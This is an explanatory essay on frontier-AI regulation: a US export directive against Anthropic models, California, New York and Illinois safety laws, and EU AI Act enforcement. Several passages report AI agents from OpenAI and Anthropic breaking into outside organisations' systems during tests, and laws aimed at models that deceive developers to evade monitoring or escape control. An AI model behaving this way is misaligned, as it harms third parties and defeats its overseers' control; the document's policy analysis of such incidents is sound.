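Three days later, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5 without a government licence, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The rule applied both inside the United States and abroad, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its users by nationality.

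Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the department sends to tell a particular company that an export needs a licence. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, officials regularly use such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters can also cover sharing controlled technology with foreigners in the United States, because the rules treat showing it to them as an export to their home country. An article in Lawfare found this legal framework plausible on its face, and noted that such a letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment.

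The details are more doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries, such as Russia and China, to restrict foreigners from all countries. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, which fits better. The essay suggests that Anthropic might have escaped both through an exemption for widely distributed software. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the restriction was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

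At first the government published neither the directive nor its reasons. Several explanations emerged through the company and the press:

- Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.
- Officials feared that foreign military intelligence services would get hold of the models.
- Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

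These problems call for different remedies. Better safeguards might fix a jailbreak, and the obvious response to an untrustworthy partner is to cut off that partner. Neither problem clearly requires withdrawing a model from the whole public.

Anthropic argued that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, that it exposed only minor vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them too. The company had strong reasons to play down the danger, since it was losing business and preparing to sell shares to the public. But some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs a cybersecurity firm, said that such information helps defenders much more than attackers, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. Officials may have had secret evidence to the contrary. Access to such evidence is one of the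 best arguments for letting the executive decide, but its secrecy leaves the public unable to judge whether a decision is sound.

Trust was already low. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports that Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and that the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk until a judge intervened. No published evidence shows that the June directive was further punishment, but a public explanation at the time would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

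The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 and wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for its releases. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Gold also reports that the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process the long-term default.

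This looked very much like the licensing that Trump's order had disclaimed less than a month earlier. It did not formally contradict the order, because the disclaimer covers only the order's own voluntary process and another clause leaves agencies' existing powers intact. A developer could therefore volunteer a model, pass the government's tests and still, a few days after release, lose permission to offer it.

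Legislators could question the decision only after it was made. Members of the House asked for an explanation on 18 June, in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) released by the office of Rep. Liccardo. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

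The affair shows that a government can act within days of a release, much faster than any legislature. If Fable was dangerous in the hands of hackers, the directive protected people from it for 18 days, though it also took the tool away from people repairing software. The directive did much less to prevent loss of control, because an export rule does not stop a company's American staff from running a model internally, where recursive self-improvement would probably begin.

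Afterwards, Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing for a review process defined by law, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 could return within days*. Anthropic had already stated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. A predictable process would suit large developers commercially, but it would also let outsiders see and challenge the grounds for a decision.

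### Trump refuses a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Trump answered two days later on Truth Social. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he offered his treatment of Anthropic as proof. That Monday he also telephoned Jensen Huang, who thinks the risks are overblown and heads Nvidia, a chipmaker that would lose sales in a slowdown.

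Trump took the same position to the United Nations on 22 September. More than 20 countries, not including the United States or China, had just urged binding safety measures for advanced AI. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that he rejected any such international control and compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. But RedState's *Trump* (2026), a conservative site's account of the speech, also quotes him as saying that the Justice Department would watch AI closely and could rein it in if necessary. The United States and China were also discussing a communication channel for AI before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that week.

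In the same speech Trump announced that his government would call AI "super intelligence", and on 29 September he ordered this by executive order. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that for now the new term means the same as "artificial intelligence" in federal law. The term therefore covers ordinary software that recognises faces or recommends films. Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence in the narrower sense now have to explain to officials that they do not mean all AI.

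Also on 29 September, six companies signed a one-page White House Accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Biden had obtained voluntary promises from similar companies in 2023. Under the Accord, the new commitments may become law, but only "over time". The Accord could still matter in court because, as Arnold & Porter note, voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

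Trump had also announced an "AI Force" on 19 September, likening it to the Space Force, the military branch created in his first term. The Indian Express' *Trump wants an ‘AI force’. What does that actually mean?* (2026) found that it had no announced structure, budget or leader. By early October it had become the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and Trump's new AI czar. Sacks, whose call stopped the May signing, will contribute to its advice as an outside participant.

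The task force must report within 120 days, by early February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter covers the dangers of excessive regulation and whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Trump had called the danger a hoax in September, and within weeks he asked officials to consider mandatory reporting. His supporters can reasonably say that an elected leader should be free to weigh growth against risk and to change course as evidence arrives. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the initiative had no durable strategy backed by Congress. If the task force recommends mandatory reporting and Trump imposes it by order, his successor could revoke that order on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's.

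## State laws in California and New York

Unlike an executive order, a state law stays in force until legislators repeal it or Congress or a court overrides it. In 2024 people worried about catastrophic AI risk sought such a law in California, home to most of the leading American developers. They wanted it to ban companies from releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass harm, and to let the state sue companies that did so. Legislators in California, and later in New York, passed bills containing the ban, but neither governor accepted it.

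### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who has since run for Congress, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. Its developer would have had to:

- protect the model from theft, and be able to shut it down promptly, before training began;
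- write a safety protocol, follow it and publish a redacted copy;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a model acting with little supervision;
- keep the model out of use, except for training and testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

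A full shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy under the developer's control. It did not cover copies of an open-weight model that other people had downloaded, but the developer still had to take reasonable care over how those people might use them. This responsibility stayed with the original developer unless someone else spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), in which case it passed to them.

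The attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones, plus damages. Those limits are $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model the bill covered, and $100 million and $300 million for a training run costing $1 billion. The fines applied only if the violation did harm or posed an imminent threat. Otherwise, a careless developer risked a court order at most. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* had already noted this feature in an earlier draft of the bill.

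The bill's sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a youth group called Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did the actors' union and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that such rules were a federal matter and that the bill could drive engineers out of the state. Meta was concerned about its effect on open-weight models. All four companies would have borne costs, directly or through their investments. Supporters had interests too. The director of the Center for AI Safety had co-founded a firm that tests AI for safety, and gave up his stake after critics raised it. Anthropic asked for changes and obtained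 many of them, including limits on penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. It then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it should have considered whether a system would make critical decisions or handle sensitive data. He noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

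The objection about size is hard to accept as decisive, because the law Newsom signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with large revenues. A more charitable reading is that he minded a crude threshold less when the duties attached to it were light.

### From the expert report to SB 53

Newsom set up a working group to study the question, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. But the group worked fairly openly, publishing a draft in March 2025 and inviting comments before its final report in June. Its near-term priorities, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists as transparency,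 incident reporting and whistleblower protection, do not give officials a say over whether a model is released.

Wiener based SB 53 on the report. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European arrangements instead. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must also do one of three things in that incident:

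1. give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois later adopted this definition. Its threshold is much lower than the one in the Delphi survey of experts, where a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 required 100 deaths or serious injuries, so the bill became stricter in this respect as it moved through the legislature.

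The definition is narrower in other ways. Its second item does not cover a criminal who directs a cyberattack with a model's help, because a human is in charge. SB 1047 had covered models that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and it excludes a slow concentration of power because the harm must come from a single incident.

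SB 53 requires any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and must send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The fine of up to $1 million per violation applies only to these larger developers. For the smallest of them, the maximum fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue, though one failure could involve several violations. A start-up that had raised billions and trained such a model but had no revenue would have to report incidents, but would face no fine under this provision for failing to do so.

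Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model are reportable only if they result in death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. SB 1047 would have required reports of thefts, escapes and failed safeguards whenever they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 therefore leaves out many near misses, which a regulator would most want to hear about while there is still time to act. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face qualifies as a reportable incident.

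The whistleblower protections are strong, but they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks. SB 1047 would have protected all employees and many contractors, who may also notice problems. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. If a covered employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

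### New York's two versions of one law

The RAISE Act passed New York's legislature in June 2025, with a near-unanimous Senate vote, as IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is much shorter than SB 1047. It did not require audits or a shutdown capability, but it kept SB 1047's central demand that a large developer not deploy a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same sums that SB 1047 would have set for the cheapest model it covered. The attorney general could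 also ask a court to stop a violation.

New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators pass a second one to change it. Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to SB 53 and treated it as her best offer, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators refused at first, and eventually won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office to oversee the law. They also changed the wording of the duty to publish a safety framework. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Legislators lost the ban on unsafe releases and the test based on spending. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December.

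Her stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The complaint has some merit, since there is no agreed way to measure when a model's risk becomes unreasonable. The bill could have directed a regulator to develop one, but the ban was removed instead. Gounardes accused technology and venture capital firms of trying to write their own safety laws. The negotiations were private, so the public cannot know which arguments or companies persuaded the governor.

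The Senate approved the rewritten law by 58 votes to 1 in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The rewrite removed the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, which senators had earlier approved almost unanimously. The original text was to take effect 90 days after signature, or about 19 March, so the ban may have been in force for about a week, though nobody seems to have tried to enforce it.

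The new version, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It cuts the fines by 90%, removes the provision for court orders, and adopts California's short list of critical incidents. Legislators restored the faster deadline, but companies will have fewer events to report. The version passed in June would probably have required a company to report the theft of a dangerous model's weights within three days, even if the thief had not yet hurt anyone, but the new version would not.

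The rewrite did make some useful changes. The threshold for deaths and injuries fell from 100 people to 50, developers must send summaries of risks from internal use, and privately held companies must name anyone who owns 5% or more. The new office, inside the Department of Financial Services, can write rules and consider further reporting requirements without new legislation, and it will charge developers for its running costs. California gave no agency comparable powers. However, New York's law lacks protection for whistleblowers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out.

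### Illinois adds auditors

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It largely copies the California and New York laws but requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, a requirement that had been dropped from SB 53. The Illinois House had passed it unanimously. Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). OpenAI also endorsed it. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements.

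An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and developers from tying payment to the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with the duty of reasonable care, which is much harder to assess, and perhaps no auditor could yet have done it well.

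In Illinois, disclosure statements and whistleblower protection begin in 2027, while frameworks and audits begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If AI development continues at its recent pace, developers will release several generations of models before the first audit.

| Bill | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum fine | Enforcer |
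|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost | Reasonable care; no use or release at unreasonable risk; yearly audits | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | Attorney general, who could also seek damages and court orders |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents in 15 days | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
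| RAISE as passed, June 2025 | Developers with over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Publish a protocol; no deployment at unreasonable risk; report in 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Attorney general, who could also seek court orders |
| RAISE as amended, March 2026 | As in SB 53 | Publish a detailed framework and follow it; name owners; report in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general; a new office writes rules |
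| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus yearly audits from 2028; report in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |

Every row in the table uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Biden's 2023 order. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, the laws will not cover those models. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold by regulation. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, starting by January 2027, and legislators would have to pass another bill to adopt them. New York's original text also covered cheaper models that learn from a larger model's output, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million, but the amendments removed this provision. Few later Californian proposals have concerned catastrophic risk. For example, a ballot initiative that campaigners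 prepared for November 2026 dealt with children's use of chatbots.

### What the laws have produced so far

Only SB 53 was in force in 2026. Its most visible result is the safety frameworks on developers' websites. Most of these companies had already published something similar voluntarily, but the state can now fine them for breaking their own commitments. This also gives them a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Whether a company is fined may therefore depend on the wording of a framework it wrote itself.

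The public cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported. California's Office of Emergency Services collects the reports through a confidential portal, and its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the portal but gives no totals. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. California must publish an anonymised summary each year from January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028, and Illinois's in 2029.

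No fine under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, but CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* says the suit rests on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. These older laws allow broader remedies than SB 53, which provides only for fines. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the true extent of its violations, even though California had passed SB 53, a transparency law, the year before. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem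 every major developer has found.

California also depends on the companies it regulates. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. That gives any governor a reason to avoid laws that might drive these companies away, though the attorney general still sued OpenAI.

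### First step or substitute

Bores said the New York deal proved that SB 53 was a first step and not a ceiling. The best evidence for this view is that Illinois added audits within ten months of SB 53's signature, and two of the companies that would have to undergo them approved. Illinois legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois hold about 40% of the American AI market, so developers have little reason to write separate rules for the other states. On the day the Illinois House voted, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes. SB 1047 never became law, so it restrained nobody. If a bill like it would reduce the danger four times as much as SB 53 does (an invented figure), insisting on it would be the better choice only if it had more than a quarter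 of SB 53's chance of being signed.

Critics can answer that the comparison leaves out how a weak law affects later ones. Hochul used SB 53 as the template for weakening a stronger bill, and industry can now offer it to Congress as a national limit. Legislators who have passed an AI safety law may also feel they have dealt with the matter. On this reading, the companies accepted disclosure because it required little of them and protected them from liability and from outside control over their releases. Their support for the Illinois audits fits this reading as well as Bores's, since auditors there can criticise a model's safeguards but cannot keep the model off the market.

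The lost provisions might have done less than either side assumes. Both release bans exempted training and testing, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. SB 1047's general duty of care might have applied, because it began before training, but a court would have had to decide what care was reasonable, probably after the event. The quarterly summaries of internal risk in the enacted laws may prove more useful than a release ban for dangers that arise inside a company. They will only be useful if state officials have the expertise to understand them, and in November 2025 Bonta's office was still planning to hire its AI expert.

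## The European Union's AI Act and its enforcement

The European Union's AI Act lets officials fine a developer, examine its models, and take them off the market. The American state laws give officials only the first of these powers. The Act applies directly in all 27 member countries and covers foreign companies that offer their models there. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules on the most capable models. Its first serious case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

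### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission, the Union's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, so software for ranking job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. It did not mention general-purpose models, which have no single use. The Council, which represents national governments, added provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. The elected Parliament wrote more detailed provisions in June 2023.

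Negotiators for the three institutions then settled the text in closed meetings called trilogues. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked them to replace binding duties on these models with codes of conduct. France had an interest in protecting Mistral, a young French developer. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company and held shares in it. The compromise of 8 December kept binding duties but reserved the heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk". Outsiders could not read the full agreed text until 22 January 2024, when the journalist Luca Bertuzzi published a leaked copy.

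OpenAI was calling for regulation in public, but in 2022 it had told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, according to a paper that Time magazine obtained through a freedom of information request. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence in Brussels, counted 97 meetings about AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. These figures show who had access, but not what anyone said or whether the lobbying changed the text. The companies did not get everything they wanted, since the binding duties survived.

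### Systemic risk and the duties attached to it

The Act defines systemic risk as the risk that the capabilities of the most advanced models will cause large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so it is much broader than California's and could include a slow concentration of power.

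The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisers, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. It can change the threshold without a new law, and the figure is under review, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These powers make the Act easier to adapt than SB 53.

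Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also:

- notify the Commission;
- test the model, and assess and mitigate its systemic risks;
- report serious incidents, with possible remedies, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

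The Act does not say how much testing is enough or which risks are acceptable. It leaves such details to a Code of Practice.

### Writing the Code of Practice

Work on the Code began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047. They published drafts in November, December and March and invited written comments on each. Outsiders could therefore follow much of the debate, unlike during the trilogues.

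Access was still unequal. Developers had separate workshops with the drafters, while most other participants attended large online meetings where, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, they could do little more than vote for one another's questions. The drafters could defend the separate workshops on the grounds that only developers knew which tests were feasible. The public also saw no further draft between March and the final text, published on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

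The safety chapter changed considerably during drafting. The first draft listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The final Code requires every signatory to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Civil rights campaigners objected to the removal of discrimination, which developers now need to assess only if they identify it as a systemic risk themselves. Automated AI research is no longer a listed risk, but developers must consider it as a capability when they look for sources of systemic risk. Between the third draft and the final text, the number of safety commitments fell from 16 to 10, partly because the drafters merged some.

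The Code requires outside evaluators, but a developer may skip them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code's rules on incidents are stricter than California's. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt.

The Code, however, requires less public disclosure than California does. Signatories send their full safety frameworks and reports on each model to the AI Office, but must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

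OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes the legal effect of such codes as limited and says that they create no presumption that a signatory complies with the law.

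### What the simplification postponed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying some of those obligations. The resulting regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was adopted on 8 July 2026.

The EU moved the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late and that many countries had not yet set up their authorities. Critics saw the delay as a concession to industry, and both explanations may be true.

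The Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, and it gave the AI Office more power over products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Inspectors may enter the company's premises, copy its records and question its staff, and a company that resists may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. But inspectors may enter only premises in the Union, and OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in California.

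### A year of duties without enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In the meantime, it planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the day after. The panel can therefore hardly have done much to fill the gap.

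The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026, Commission officials had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but still could not test it. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it, even though the institute has no comparable law behind it. OpenAI volunteered access to its own cyber model, but the Commission could not require either company to provide access.

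Since 2 August 2026 it can. The rules for doing so are in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026):

1. The Commission may demand information and access to a model. Access can extend to its source code and weights and to the infrastructure that hosts it, and may go further than the developer's own employees enjoy. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.
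2. It may appoint outside experts to run the tests, after considering any contracts they have had with the developer in at least the previous year.
3. If it opens formal proceedings and reaches preliminary findings against the company, the company has at least 21 days to answer in writing.
4. The Commission can then impose a fine, and it has separate powers to order safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

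In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the European market before proceedings open, if the model threatens serious harm and the Commission provisionally finds a breach of the Act. The American government did something similar to Fable 5, but European law sets out the grounds in advance.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million, whereas SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The €15 million maximum also applies to start-ups with no revenue, which SB 53's fines do not cover. The 7% maximum quoted in some news reports is for practices the Act bans outright.

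The AI Office is small for this task. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The scientific panel adds 60 part-time advisers, including Bengio, and several members work for organisations whose business is testing models. The panel gives the Office expertise it would struggle to hire, but also creates some potential conflicts of interest that the Office must manage.

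### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Act soon faced its first test. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Officials said both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

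Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that by early September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to selected developers, without naming them. On 9 October it called a special meeting of the scientific panel about loss of control and recursive self-improvement. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under investigation. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Officials also asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the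 companies had changed their risk assessments since, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The replies arrived on 24 November.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies to its questions. It has published neither the questions nor the replies, so the public knows about the case mainly through leaks and a few speeches.

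### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before their release. If the agents ran on unreleased models, both exclusions seem to apply.

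Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is sensible policy, but it is hard to find in the Act's text. The Act applies when somebody supplies a model or system to others or puts it to use, and nobody supplied the escaped agents to anyone. To apply the Act to them, a judge would have to treat an accident as a kind of release.

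A better argument starts from the duty to assess risk. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that a provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before its release. On this reading, the exclusion protects a developer that tests a model and never offers it in Europe, but a developer that later sells the model there must have managed the risks of building and testing it. The Commission appears to be thinking along these lines, since Bloomberg's sources describe the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument would be stronger for any model already on sale when the test took place, because the exclusion covers only what happens before a model goes on sale.

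Pistillo, of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is more concerned with models that companies use only internally. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and a developer could keep a much more capable model to itself for longer while using it to build the next one. Pistillo argues that the Act generally covers such use, with a narrow exception for systems built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo separates science from product development by the scale and purpose of the work, two tests borrowed from the Union's chemicals law. The exception would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a system that makes a company's training runs more efficient.

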